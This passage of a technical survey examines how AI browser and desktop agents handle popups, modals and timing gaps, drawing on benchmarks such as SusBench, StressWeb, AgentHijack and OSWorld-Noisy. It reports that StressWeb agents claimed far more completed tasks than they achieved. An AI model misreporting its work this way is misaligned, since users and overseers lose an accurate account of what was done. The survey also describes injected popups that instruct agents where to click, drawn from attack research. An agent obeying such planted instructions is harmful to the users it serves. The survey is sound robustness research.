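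Browsers haven't always done so. *AX* (Mazzoni, 2024), a bug report for WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari, described two failures. In one of its modes, WebKit mishandled `aria-modal` dialogs that a script added to the page later, and it had no rule for picking the innermost of nested dialogs. The fix made WebKit ignore everything outside a dialog while keyboard focus is inside it, and handle nested dialogs as Chrome does. A later report with the same title (Hoffman, 2025) had WebKit also consider `z-index` when deciding what to ignore. Because the first fix depends on keyboard focus, a consent banner that appears without taking focus might leave the whole background in the tree.

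Even a correct declaration helps only if the agent's software uses the browser's accessibility tree. Software that builds its own text from the DOM has to look for these declarations itself.

Websites are therefore partly at fault. *Building Browser Agents* attributes poor accessibility on many production sites to developers not putting in the extra effort, rather than deliberately leaving those features out. Screen reader users have run into the same undeclared popups for years. Incorrect declarations can also do harm. If a developer marks a harmless footer banner as modal, the browser may hide a page that the visitor could have used.

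### Asking the browser what is on top

When a site doesn't declare its popups, the agent's software can still detect which elements cover others by running a hit test, which returns the topmost element at a given point. The JavaScript function for this is `document.elementFromPoint(x, y)`.

Suppose the centre of the "Add to cart" button is at (640, 420). The software calls the function with those coordinates and gets back the paragraph "We use cookies." That paragraph isn't the button or anything inside it, so a click there would miss the button. The software can then leave the button out of the text or mark it as covered.

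A hit test checks one point at one moment. A banner may cover a button's centre but leave its edge free, and a popup may open just after the test. For a point inside a frame, the test returns the frame itself rather than the button within it. It returns nothing for points outside the visible part of the page, and native dialogs don't appear in its results.

Running such checks on every element takes time. Browser Use reports making thousands of calls to the browser to check elements' positions, opacity, painting order and other properties. The delay when every call had to pass through Playwright was one reason it dropped that library. Painting order is a useful shortcut because Chrome can return it for a whole page in one snapshot. If an element painted later completely covers one painted earlier, the earlier one is probably hidden. Browser Use removes such elements by default, though its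 documentation calls the setting "slightly experimental".

Caution is justified when filtering covered elements out of a page's text. Many modals come with a translucent grey layer over the rest of the page, and a person can still read a product's price through it. If a filter treats that layer as solid, the price disappears from the text, and an agent that only needed the price has to respond to the cookie popup first.

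In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe software that drops covered elements from the accessibility tree and adds the mark `[OVERLAY]` to dialogs that block the page. They instruct the model to handle those dialogs first. This restores the stacking order in the simplest form an agent could use. It is unclear how much the mark helps, because they didn't compare agents with and without it, and only 13 of the 963 changes they made to their test websites were overlays or interrupting modals.

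In version 1.0 of Browser Use, the model instead writes a short Python program at each step to inspect or operate the browser, then reads the output. The model is no longer limited to one fixed list, so it could run a hit test itself, but it could also write a program that reads the price without checking whether anything is in the way.

### One consent modal in four formats

Takeshita and colleagues give the most direct comparison of observation formats when a modal is open. Their method processes a flattened accessibility tree of the whole desktop in three stages: it separates modals from the background, removes redundant text, and groups what remains into regions such as the address bar and the page content. It also replaces each element's top-left corner and size with the coordinates of its centre, which is a safer place to click.

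The first stage finds modals mainly by comparing successive snapshots. If at least 30% of the earlier elements in the page's changeable areas are still in place, allowing for scrolling, the software assumes that the screen is the same and treats any new elements as a possible modal. (Exceptions cover very sparse screens and very large modals.) It then adds up points:

- 2 points for each new dialog, menu or similar container;
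- minus half a point for each image, label, heading or paragraph;
- extra points for controls with names like "OK", "Cancel" or "Agree";
- 1 point if there are six or more new elements, and minus 3 if there are only one or two and none is a dialog or menu.

The method counts an element as a modal if its total is 1 or more. Suppose the lamp shop's banner opens a few seconds after the page, with no declared role. Its paragraph subtracts half a point, and its two buttons add nothing because "Accept" and "Reject" are not on the list of names. The total is −0.5, so the method misses the banner. With `role="dialog"`, the total would be 1.5 and the method would find it. In this case, the method still depends on the site's markup, although it is meant to make up for poor markup.

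When there is no comparable earlier snapshot, as on a newly opened page, the software searches for words such as "cookie", "privacy", "accept" and "reject" and groups those that are close together. It immediately counts a wide group near the top or bottom of the screen as a modal. Other groups must score well on how central they are, how many keywords they include and whether they contain controls. This method would probably catch the lamp shop's banner if it was open from the start, but it is less suited to a newsletter form offering 10% off.

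Takeshita and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3-VL-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on 358 desktop computer tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. They also closely examined one task, in which a privacy consent modal covered a flight-booking page. None of the four formats combined a picture with text.

| Observation | What happened at the consent modal | Success on 358 tasks | Average input tokens |
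|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | The agent recognised the modal but kept clicking the wrong spot until it ran out of steps | 7.0% | not compared |
| Flattened tree | The agent tried to use the booking page behind the modal and failed | 15.6% | 8,758 |
| Lines chosen by LineRetriever | The modal was missing from the text, and the agent closed it by accident | 15.1% | 3,096 |
| Full A11y-Compressor | The agent tried to close the modal, then set the required switches and confirmed | 20.7% | 1,910 |

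A missing popup can confuse an agent. In one case with LineRetriever, the model that chose which lines of the page to keep left out a modal. The agent clicked the departure airport, Tokyo-Haneda, to edit it, but nothing changed because the modal was blocking the page. It then tried to reach the field with the keyboard, landed in the browser's address bar, and reloaded the page, which closed the modal by accident. Someone who saw only the later steps might mistake this for skilful recovery. The line-choosing model was Qwen3-4B, which is small, and a stronger model might have kept the modal.

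The overall scores are weaker evidence about modals than the case study, because most of the tasks did not involve consent banners. The full method completed 74 tasks and the plain tree 56. Of the 44 Chrome tasks, the full method completed 11 and the plain tree 8. Most of the improvement came from other programs, including a word processor and an email client.

Modal detection by itself scored 13.4%, below the plain tree. Takeshita and colleagues explain that the agent did get past modal dialogs but often failed at a later step. That explains why detection didn't help much, but not why the score fell. The drop amounts to eight tasks, six of them in an image editor and a media player, where cookie banners are very unlikely to be the problem. The detector may have mistaken ordinary menus or panels for modals there, or the difference may be due to chance. The other two stages didn't beat the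 plain tree by themselves either. Removing redundant text scored 15.6%, and grouping elements scored 13.4%. If the 20.7% reflects a real improvement, it comes from combining the stages.

The scoring rule also flatters every format. Takeshita and colleagues ran each task twice and counted it as a success if either attempt worked, to reduce the effect of slow systems and varying model output. If an agent has a chance *p* of completing a task in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in two is

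1 − (1 − *p*)²

With *p* at 11% for every task, this gives about 20.7%. If instead the agent always succeeded at some tasks and always failed at the others, the second attempt would add nothing and the single-attempt rate would also be 20.7%. The full method's true single-attempt rate is therefore probably between 11% and 20.7%. This is the relevant rate for someone who asks an agent to book a flight once.

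## Popups that are visible but misread, or that appear too late

A model can fail to close a popup even when the popup is fully visible in its input. It has to recognise that the popup blocks the page, find the control that closes it, and specify a point on that control. The screenshot agent in the A11y-Compressor case study, for instance, recognised the consent modal but kept clicking the wrong spot. Timing adds another difficulty, because a popup may open while the model is still responding to an earlier screenshot.

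### Finding and hitting the close button

A dimmed background is a strong clue that a box in a screenshot blocks the page, but some modals don't have one. A model that mistakes such a modal for page content will click on something behind it. A model can also mistake a harmless cookie bar for a modal and waste a step closing it.

The close control is often a small cross with no text, the kind of target models have had the most trouble locating. *ScreenSpot-Pro* (2025) tests whether a model can click the right control in crowded windows of professional software on high-resolution screens. The best model at the time hit 18.9% of the targets, GPT-4o hit 0.9%, and icons were harder than text. By the end of that year, the best model in the *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025) hit 67.9%, or 73.5% when it could zoom in. The gain from zooming suggests that some of the misses came from lost detail.

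Larger models help most with the smallest targets. *Seg2Click* (2026) compares models of 0.8 and 9 billion parameters trained the same way. The larger model was 13.90 percentage points more accurate on targets that filled at most 0.01% of the screenshot, and 4.62 points more accurate on targets that filled more than 0.1%. On a 1920 × 1080 screen, 0.01% is a square about 14 pixels wide, roughly the size of a small "×" button. These benchmarks don't measure how often an agent can close a newsletter form, since a web popup usually has fewer controls than a professional toolbar.

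Agent software often shrinks screenshots before sending them to the model, which makes small controls harder to hit. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) ran agents on a 1920 × 1080 screen but sent the models 1280 × 720 screenshots. At that scale, a close button 24 pixels square shrinks to 16 pixels square and loses more than half its area. The software then multiplies the model's coordinates by 1.5 to convert them to screen coordinates, which also multiplies any error. If the model aims 9 pixels to the side of the button's centre in the screenshot, the click lands 13.5 pixels from the centre on the screen and misses.

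An agent can also describe the close button correctly but click in the wrong place because it gets the coordinates wrong. One of the models that Su and colleagues used gave coordinates for a different resolution unless its instructions stated the size of the screenshot.

Agents can struggle with dense layouts even when every control is legible. *Building Browser Agents* gives the example of a popup date picker with cells 24 pixels wide. In tests in October 2025, OpenAI's Atlas browser frequently chose the wrong day and sometimes needed several minutes of attempts. Drawing a number on every cell didn't solve the problem, because the labels overlapped and made the screenshot unreadable. Laying a grid over the page also failed, because squares small enough to pick out one cell covered the interface underneath. The author sells an agent that relies mainly on page text, and models have improved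 since the tests, but overlapping labels would hamper a newer model too.

### SusBench: two kinds of advertisement

*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that saw only screenshots with agents that also received a list of page elements. It studied dark patterns, designs that push visitors into choices they didn't intend. A browser extension inserted 123 such designs into 55 live shopping, travel, food and media sites, and Guo and colleagues wrote 313 tasks that took users past them. Five agents and 29 people (median age 25) took part. The people thought they were in a study of online shopping, and 25 of the 29 believed the designs came from the sites themselves.

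Two of the nine design types are directly relevant to misreading. A popup advertisement covers the page and has a promotional button and a way to close the ad. A disguised advertisement is part of the page and looks like a normal control, such as a second "Start building your pizza" button marked as sponsored. The agent or person failed by clicking the promotional button or the fake control.

| Who did the task | What they saw | Avoided popup ads | Avoided disguised ads |
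|---|---|---|---|
| People | The screen | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Browser Use with GPT-5 | Screenshot and elements | 100% | 69.0% |
| Browser Use with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Screenshot and elements | 96.6% | 45.2% |
| Browser Use with Claude Sonnet 4 | Screenshot and elements | 93.1% | 46.7% |
| OpenAI's agent (GPT-4o) | Screenshot only | 65.5% | 83.9% |
| Anthropic's agent (Claude Sonnet 4) | Screenshot only | 65.5% | 83.9% |

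The most useful comparison is between the two agents that ran on Claude Sonnet 4. The model avoided 27.6 points more of the popup ads when it had page elements, and 37.2 points more of the disguised ads when it had only screenshots. The largest gap on disguised ads was 38.7 points, between the screenshot agents and Browser Use with Gemini.

Guo and colleagues looked for an explanation in the recorded runs. On the site of the delivery company UPS, the popup's close button was in the corner and deliberately hard to see. A screenshot agent had only the faint image of the button to work from, but Browser Use had found the button in the HTML, drawn a box around it and added it to the model's list of elements. On the Starbucks site, a fake button sat near the real checkout button, with a small "Advertisement" label above it. Browser Use drew its box around the fake button but left out the label,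 so the button looked like a normal control in the element list. An agent using the full screenshot could see both the label and the button.

So the element list helped when the important element was a control and hurt when it was text beside the control. This explanation fits the examples, but Guo and colleagues didn't test it by removing the list from Browser Use and rerunning the same tasks. The two agents built on Claude Sonnet 4 also differed in their instructions and tools.

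The samples are small, with about 29 popup encounters per agent, so 65.5% means that the agent avoided the promotion in 19 encounters and clicked it in 10. After correcting for multiple comparisons, Guo and colleagues found no significant difference between any two participants, human or agent, on any single type of design. They did find that participants differed significantly in their overall pattern of strengths and weaknesses.

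An avoidance rate also doesn't measure how often agents get past popups, because Guo and colleagues excluded runs in which the agent never responded to the design. These runs made up between 6.4% and 12.8% of the tasks, depending on the agent. A run could be excluded because the agent kept reloading the page until its attempts ran out, even though that agent had recognised the popup as an obstacle and failed to get past it.

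### When the picture and the text disagree

An agent that receives both a screenshot and the page's text can also read the screenshot correctly but then give the wrong answer from the text. In *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 120 cases, each pairing a real web page with text in which one value had been changed. In one example, a control on the screen read "Reservations" while the text called it "Budget Truck". From the screenshot alone, the models answered correctly in 85% to 93% of cases. With the altered text added, they switched to the wrong value in 30% to 75% of the cases they had answered correctly. GPT-5.4, the newest OpenAI model tested, switched in 51%.

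This matters for popups because software rarely captures a page's text and screenshot at the same instant. Zhang and colleagues collected unedited examples from live websites where the text was a few seconds older than the screenshot and a clock, counter or price had changed in between. Models followed the outdated text in up to 88% of these cases. If a consent banner opened between the two captures, it would appear in the screenshot but not in the text.

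A model may still detect a whole dialog more easily than a changed price. Zhang and colleagues asked about single values and found that capable models mostly relied on the picture when the question was about an icon or the type of a control.

### The chance of a popup in the gap

The screen can change between an agent's screenshot and its action because the model takes time to answer. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured this delay on ten desktop tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. It averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds.

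A simple model gives the chance that a popup opens during such a delay. Suppose popups arrive at random at an average rate *λ*, independently of each other and of the agent, and the delay is *d*. Divide the delay into *n* short slices. The chance that no popup arrives in one slice is about 1 − *λd*/*n*, so the chance that none arrives in the whole delay is

(1 − *λd*/*n*)ⁿ

As the slices become shorter and *n* grows, this approaches exp(−*λd*). The chance of at least one popup is therefore

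1 − exp(−*λd*)

With one arrival a minute and a six-second delay, *λd* is 0.1 and the chance is about 9.5%. Xu's shortest and longest delays would give 5.2% and 19.8%. For short delays, the chance is nearly proportional to the delay, so a model that answers twice as fast roughly halves the chance.

The formula is only an illustration, because real popups rarely appear at random times. Many open on a timer or when the visitor scrolls. Suppose the lamp shop opens a newsletter form five seconds after the page loads. An agent that takes its first screenshot at one second and clicks at seven and a half seconds will miss the form on every visit, but the form won't pose this risk on later steps.

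When an agent's scrolling triggers a popup, the agent may take its next screenshot before the popup appears. Su and colleagues found that the official agent scripts for OSWorld, a desktop benchmark, wait between 0 and 10 seconds after an action. In their own runs, half the screens settled within 1.22 seconds, but one in a hundred took more than 15.8 seconds. A fixed two-second wait would be longer than necessary for most actions and would still miss a form that slides in after three seconds.

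### How often the page really changes

Su and colleagues recorded the screen ten times a second while an agent worked through 100 OSWorld tasks. On 17.4% of the steps, something visible changed between the screenshot and the action. Most of these changes didn't touch the place where the agent was about to act. Changes around the target affected 1.2% of clicks and other targeted actions.

Web pages can be much less stable. On 49 browser tasks chosen because the page keeps changing, such as live dashboards, carousels and games, 15.9% of targeted actions were aimed at a target that had changed when the software made no final check before acting. The rate for ordinary shopping and booking sites is probably between this figure and the OSWorld one, because only nine of the 100 OSWorld tasks were in Chrome and few shopping sites change as often as a game. Neither figure includes a separate rate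 for popups.

### What a late popup does to a click

*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case on the *Forbes* homepage. After the page finishes loading, the agent chooses where to click. An advertisement then loads over part of that area, and the click opens the advertiser's page. A person would see the advertisement appear and not click, but the agent has already committed to a point on the screen.

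Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine pages they built and five real websites. One of their pages has a subscription popup that appears exactly where the button for entering an article had been. Seven of the agents acted by screen coordinates, and all seven failed in every case where a popup, carousel or late-loading advertisement changed the layout. The other three, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser Use, specified a page element instead of coordinates and passed all of those cases. An action tied to an element still applies to that element if it is on the page, and usually fails with an error if it isn't.

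How an agent acted mattered more than how it observed the page. One agent, Midscene, read the page's structure but clicked by coordinates, and it failed like the agents that used screenshots. Selecting an element by name did not help when the element stayed in place but its meaning changed. All ten agents bought a ticket whose price had risen above the user's limit while the model was computing its next action.

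A late banner can also move a button without covering it. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, built a page where a banner moves the target button two seconds after the page appears. In all 100 trials, an agent using Qwen3.8-27B chose the right button but missed it when clicking. When the software adjusted the click to the button's new position just before sending it, all 100 succeeded. The model was the same and no faster, so the outdated position caused all the failures.

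That repair works because the right action is still to click the same button. If a modal covers "Add to cart", correcting the click position doesn't help, and the model has to decide again. The page may change again during that extra model call. Chen and Wang had an agent click a slowly drifting balloon. Its original click succeeded in all 100 trials, but it never succeeded when it restarted on a newer screenshot, because the extra delay made the new click late. When the balloon jumped once and then stayed still, restarting worked in 99 trials. Most modals resemble the second case, since they open once and stay open until the user responds.

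### Batches of actions

Sending actions in batches saves time. On a form with 28 fields, the agent in *Building Browser Agents* needed 10 tool calls with batches and 38 without, and finished in 104.5 seconds instead of 245.1.

When an agent runs a batch of actions from one snapshot, the snapshot is older at each successive action. If the model takes six seconds to answer and every action takes one second, the first of five actions starts six seconds after the snapshot and the fifth starts at ten. At one popup a minute, the chance that a popup has opened rises from 9.5% for the first action to 15.4% for the fifth. A popup that opens early in the batch can disrupt every later action.

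Batching still has an advantage because it shortens the whole task. At the same rate, fewer than two popups would open during the faster run on that form, compared with about four during the slower one. Batching therefore reduces the number of interruptions but puts more actions at risk in each. It works better for a plain form on a settled page than in the first seconds after a page loads, when consent banners and newsletter forms tend to open.

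### Versioned references

Agents that name the element they want to act on usually use its number in the latest text snapshot, and these numbers can go out of date. *Building Browser Agents* gives the example of a page where number 10 is "Cancel" in one snapshot and "Delete" in the next. If the model is still using the first snapshot when the software has moved on to the second, its attempt to click "Cancel" will click "Delete" instead.

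The remedy is to include the snapshot number in each element reference, so that `1:10` means element 10 in snapshot 1. If the software is now on snapshot 2, it rejects the action and reports an error, and the model can choose again from the new list. The failed action uses a step but does no damage. Never reusing an element's code would also prevent the mix-up, but longer codes take up more of the model's input.

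A version number protects the agent from confusing two snapshots. It doesn't guarantee that the newest snapshot still matches the page. Suppose the software changes the number only when it takes a new snapshot, and the lamp shop opens its newsletter form late:

1. At 0 seconds, the software takes snapshot 1, in which `1:10` is "Add to cart".
2. At 4 seconds, the form opens over the button. The software hasn't taken another snapshot, so the current version is still 1.
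3. At 6 seconds, the model asks for a click on `1:10`. The versions match and the button still exists, so the software goes ahead.

The result depends on how the software clicks. If it sends a mouse click to the middle of the button, the form receives the click. If it activates the button through the DOM, the lamp may go into the cart even though a person couldn't have clicked there, and the form stays open for the next step. A hit test just before the click would reveal the form. Versions also don't help agents that click by coordinates, because those agents have no reference to check.

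Batching actions weakens the protection further. All the references in a batch come from one snapshot, so the software has to accept that snapshot's version until the batch finishes. Otherwise the second action would always fail.

### Looking again before acting

Jiang and colleagues reduced the gap by monitoring the page while the model was processing. Their software uses two built-in browser functions, one that reports changes to the DOM and one that reports changes in element size. Just before an action, it checks whether either has reported a change. If so, it cancels the action and alerts the user.

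They added this check to OpenAI's sample agent, which had failed in all 14 cases, and ran each case ten times. The check stopped every failure, while an instruction telling the model to be careful about page updates stopped none. It took less than 0.05 seconds per step and left about 0.13 seconds in which a popup could still appear undetected. At one popup a minute, the formula gives a risk of about 0.2%.

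The result shows that the check prevents wrong actions, but Jiang and colleagues didn't report how many tasks the protected agent completed. They acknowledge that advertisements and other widgets change constantly for harmless reasons, and each change can cancel an action. The check also monitors only the DOM and the layout, so it would miss a native dialog.

Comparing screenshots has the same trouble with harmless changes. Xu's method takes a fresh screenshot before each click and cancels the click if the area around the target, or enough of the rest of the screen, looks different. Su and colleagues tested it on their 49 changing web pages, where it lowered success from 39.5% to 33.3%. The loss was mainly on dashboards and short-lived notifications, because the method couldn't distinguish a routine refresh from a change that mattered. The method also misses changes that aren't visible. In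 Xu's own tests, it caught almost none of the cases where a fully transparent layer covered the page and intercepted the click.

Su and colleagues' alternative, NightWatch, uses a small model to detect changes that matter, such as a new dialog or something that now covers the target. It can interrupt the main model, cancel a click, or signal to the agent that the page has settled. On the changing pages, 3.6% of its actions met a changed target, compared with 15.9% for the same system without the ability to cancel.

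The effect on task completion was smaller. The success rate rose from 39.5% to 44.2% with one main model and stayed at 34.7% with another. Results varied by four or five points between runs, so the rise may be due to chance.

### Popups that come and go between screenshots

Some popups close by themselves. After a click, a shop may show "Sorry, this lamp is out of stock" for only three seconds. Li and Shi (2026) point out in *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* that agents typically take one screenshot every three to five seconds, so such a message can appear and vanish between screenshots. The next screenshot shows an ordinary product page, and the agent may wrongly conclude that it has completed the task.

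Checking the page before the next click doesn't catch a message that has already disappeared. Li and Shi's software samples the screen about three times a second between steps and passes the frames that changed to the model. The model writes a short note about anything new, and the note stays in its history after the software drops the images. Success on their 100 tasks rose by 17 to 48 points across models ranging from small to leading ones, although part of that gain came from adding sound, which many of the tasks required.

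Su and colleagues repeated the method without sound and without its list of page elements. On ten tasks with short-lived notifications, the agent succeeded 36.7% of the time both with and without the extra frames. The software had rarely classed a change as large enough to keep, so it passed on only one frame every three steps.

Even when an agent captures a notification, it may not be able to act on it in time. In one of Chen and Wang's tests, the agent had to click a notification that disappeared after four seconds. It identified the right target every time but took 5.3 seconds to answer, so it failed every trial. When the page waited for the answer, the same agent succeeded in every trial.

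## How much ordinary popups reduce task success

Most popups are harmless interruptions, not attacks. To measure how much they reduce an agent's success rate, researchers run the same agent on the same tasks with and without them. If the rate falls from 40% to 30%, the absolute loss is 10 percentage points and the relative loss is 25%. The relative loss helps in comparing strong agents with weak ones, but it can look dramatic when the starting score is low.

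A test also needs to let the agent act, because much of the difficulty is in getting back to the task. GUI-Robust, a 2025 dataset of 5,318 tasks with seven kinds of disturbance, uses a question-and-answer format, as Sun, Zhu and colleagues note in *AgentHijack* (2026). A model can recognise a popup in such a test, but it never has to deal with the result of a wrong click. *D-GARA* (2025) tests live interaction on Android phones. Its interruptions include low-battery warnings and location requests, and developers can add their own.

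### Popups on test websites

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test for web agents in *StressWeb*. They generated ten working websites, wrote 149 tasks for them, and ran every task in a clean version and six disturbed versions. In the popup version, windows with varying messages and controls interrupted the task until the agent dealt with them. The model had up to 100 steps, and at each step it received the current screenshot, two earlier ones, the page's HTML and the history of its actions.

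The score is the share of checkpoints the agent passes, such as reaching the right page or filling in a form correctly. An agent can therefore score 50% without finishing half its tasks.

| Model | Checkpoints passed, clean | With popups | Relative loss | Average steps, clean | With popups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 61.4% | 50.3% | 18% | 48.6 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.3% | 49.0% | 17% | 49.5 | 67.1 |
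| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.5% | 45.2% | 21% | 64.4 | 74.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 55.5% | 39.8% | 28% | 66.4 | 78.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 42.3% | 23% | 66.2 | 80.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 52.7% | 40.9% | 22% | 60.0 | 68.5 |
| GLM-4.6V | 46.7% | 38.0% | 19% | 61.0 | 66.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 38.5% | 10% | 79.8 | 85.8 |
| People | 100% | 100% | 0% | 7.0 | 9.7 |

The average score across the eight models fell from 53.9% to 43.0%, a relative loss of about a fifth. A higher clean score didn't guarantee a smaller loss, since Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest clean score and the smallest loss. Newer models have since replaced the leading models in this table, so we can infer little about current products from the exact percentages.

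The people in the test, computer science graduate students, needed fewer than three extra steps on average, so the popups could be closed without much trouble. The models used about 11 extra steps and still passed fewer checkpoints, though their averages include failed runs, which may have continued aimlessly until the limit.

Popups reduced task success more than unreliable controls did. In another version of the sites, clicks and typing failed at random 35% of the time, and the models averaged 46.1%. A failed click leaves the page as it was, so an agent can try again, whereas a popup requires a different action. The worst version silently changed some single clicks to double clicks, and the average fell to 26.2%.

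Agents also claimed more completed tasks than they had achieved, even on the clean sites, and the disturbances widened the gap. The gap was largest with the changed clicks, where agents claimed 5.3 times the real number.

Bai and colleagues can adjust how often popups appear, so the loss of a fifth is specific to the frequency they chose and the sites they generated. A single consent banner on a shop's site might reduce an agent's success much less.

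### A popup painted on the screenshot

Desktop tests have produced both much larger and much smaller losses. The larger ones come from Sun and colleagues, who applied each of nine disturbances to all 369 tasks in the OSWorld desktop benchmark, making 3,321 disturbed tasks. The disturbances were popups, changes in screen resolution, marks drawn over the screen, subtitles, an extra application opening, simulated accidental clicks, minimised windows, a lost network connection, and a locked screen. The agents worked from screenshots alone.

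By default, the popup covered up to a quarter of the screen (960 × 540 pixels out of 1920 × 1080). It had an "OK" button and a message about installing an extension, with instructions for the agent to click at certain coordinates to continue.

The software took an ordinary screenshot, drew a popup on it, and gave the altered image to the model. Because no such window existed on the desktop, a click on the painted "OK" would land on whatever was really at that point, and no click could close the popup. This is the reverse of an observation gap, since the popup is in the observation but not on the real screen. The settings specify a step for the accidental click but none for the popup, which suggests that the software painted it on every screenshot.

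| Model | Success, clean | With popups | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 24.21% | 10.28% | 58% |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 22.38% | 15.51% | 31% |
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 16.20% | 13.09% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 10.99% | 1.86% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.11% | 5.20% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 5.38% | 1.44% | 73% |
| GLM-4.5V | 4.24% | 0.86% | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.23% | 1.41% | 67% |
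| Llama 3.2 90B | 3.97% | 0.77% | 81% |

UI-TARS-1.5-7B, one of a family of models trained specially to operate graphical interfaces, had the best score without disturbances, but popups cut its successes by more than half, from the equivalent of about 89 tasks to about 38. Popups were the most damaging of the nine disturbances for five of the nine models. The general-purpose models completed too few tasks without popups for their percentage losses to mean much. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's loss of two thirds, for example, is a fall from about 16 tasks to 5. Newer models have also replaced these general-purpose ones.

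These losses probably overstate the effect of a popup that an agent can close, and may also overstate the effect of one with a neutral message. Sun and colleagues meant to imitate everyday interruptions, such as a chat window, but they drew the popups using a method from an earlier study of popup attacks. A message with instructions on where to click may attract clicks that a plain notice would not.

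### What the agent did wrong, and two repairs

Sun and colleagues describe three patterns in the failed runs of UI-TARS-1.5-7B. The first is that visual disturbances made the model click in the wrong place. It clicked the popup even when the button it needed was fully visible, and under other disturbances it clicked beside the target or in the wrong window.

Second, the agent misunderstood changes it hadn't caused. When an accidental click opened a menu, the agent followed the menu and tried to save a file it had not yet created. When the software minimised a window, the agent assumed that its last action had closed it. Such an agent could easily mistake a newsletter form that opened by itself for the result of its last click, and fill it in.

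Third, it assumed that the computer was working normally at the start. It kept trying to use websites when there was no network connection, and kept acting on a locked screen even though it didn't know the password.

They then made two changes to the agent. One was to retrain the model by reinforcement learning on 128 tasks from the benchmark. The model attempted each task four times, on screens with randomly chosen visual disturbances, and learned from which attempts succeeded. If all four failed, the software replaced one with an earlier successful attempt, if available, so that the model had a success to learn from.

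The other change added an "onlooker", a second model that watches the screen. Before the task starts, the onlooker checks for a login screen or a lost connection and requests a repair if it finds either. After each action, it compares the screenshots from before and after and writes a sentence about what changed. These sentences go into the history that the main model reads, which should help it distinguish the effects of its own actions from outside events.

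With both changes, the agent completed 27.80% of the clean tasks and 21.51% of the tasks with popups. Popups now reduced its successes by 23% instead of 58%. The retraining is the more likely cause of the improvement because the onlooker's initial check doesn't cover popups, although its summaries may have helped.

It is less clear that the improvement would carry over to real popups. The agent trained on tasks and disturbances from the same benchmark, and in the published example it succeeds by no longer clicking the popup unnecessarily. Ignoring a popup is the right response when it is purely visual or is a consent banner that blocks nothing, but an agent that ignored a real modal could not continue the task.

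### One interruption and eight attempts

Zhou, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *ENVS*, measured a much smaller loss with the same model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B. Their benchmark, OSWorld-Noisy, interrupts desktop tasks with real windows and events. It has 153 small programs for this purpose:

- 45 imitate another person using the computer, for instance by taking notes or browsing folders in a different application.
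- 99 produce notifications, update dialogs, permission requests, browser prompts and similar interruptions.
- 9 interfere with the agent's own window, mostly by moving, shrinking or partly covering it.

The programs never type or click in windows they didn't open, and they never touch the files that determine the score. An agent can recover from any interruption with a few ordinary actions, such as pressing Escape, waiting, or returning to the right window.

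In the test, each task had exactly one interruption, at the same moment for every model. The interruptions came from 24 programs kept out of training. The agent had eight attempts at each task, with up to 15 steps per attempt. A task counted as completed if at least one attempt succeeded.

UI-TARS-1.5-7B solved 68 of the 300 tasks (22.7%) without interruptions and 61 (20.3%) with them, a relative loss of about 10%. The second score combines all kinds of interruption, so the loss from popups alone could be larger or smaller.

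### Why the same model lost 58% in one test and 10% in the other

The most obvious difference is how long the popup lasts. The painted popup apparently stayed for the whole task, covering up to a quarter of every screenshot. The interruptions in OSWorld-Noisy appeared once, and the agent could close them, ignore them or wait. Some, such as a notification in a corner, may have needed no response.

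Scoring the best of eight attempts also hides much of the effect of interruptions. It inflates scores in the same way as the best-of-two scoring in the A11y-Compressor tests, but more strongly. Suppose interruptions cut the chance of success in a single attempt from 50% to 25%. With eight independent attempts, the score falls only from 99.6% to 90.0%, even though a user who asks once would see the agent fail three times in four.

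On the 86 tasks that the base model could sometimes solve, its actual score fell from 73.3% to 66.3%, a relative loss of about 10%. By the same calculation, if all these tasks were equally hard, the chance of success in a single attempt would have fallen from about 15.2% to 12.7%, a loss of about 16%. The tasks weren't equally hard, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that scoring can't explain the whole difference between the two tests.

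The tasks also differed. Zhou, Zhong and colleagues started with 368 OSWorld tasks, then removed 13 with unstable scoring and 55 that needed websites they couldn't reach without a special connection. This cut the number of Chrome tasks from 46 to 16. Both tests therefore measure performance in word processors, spreadsheets and image editors more than in browsers, and OSWorld-Noisy has hardly any browser tasks.

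On the remaining 214 tasks in OSWorld-Noisy, the base model solved five without interruptions and four with them. When a model can't do most of a benchmark's tasks even without interruptions, the absolute drop in its success rate will look small.

Even the clean scores differ. UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored 24.21% in AgentHijack, which doesn't mention scoring the best of several attempts, and 22.7% in OSWorld-Noisy with eight attempts. The tests also used different random-sampling settings and possibly different step limits (AgentHijack gives its limit as 10 steps in one place and 15 in another). No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown.

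### What training with interruptions improved

*ENVS* mainly presents a more efficient way to train agents. Its software explores a task on several virtual desktops at once, trying different actions from the same point, and keeps the runs that pass the task's check. The model then learns to imitate those runs. Zhou, Zhong and colleagues trained one version of the model on undisturbed runs and another on a mix of undisturbed and interrupted runs. They compared both with ARPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model learns from its own attempts during training.

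| Training of UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Success on clean tasks | Success on interrupted tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 22.7% | 20.3% |
| ENVS, clean | 30.3% | 28.3% |
| ENVS, with interruptions | 29.0% | 29.0% |
| ARPO, clean | 26.7% | 23.7% |
| ARPO, with interruptions | 22.3% | 21.7% |

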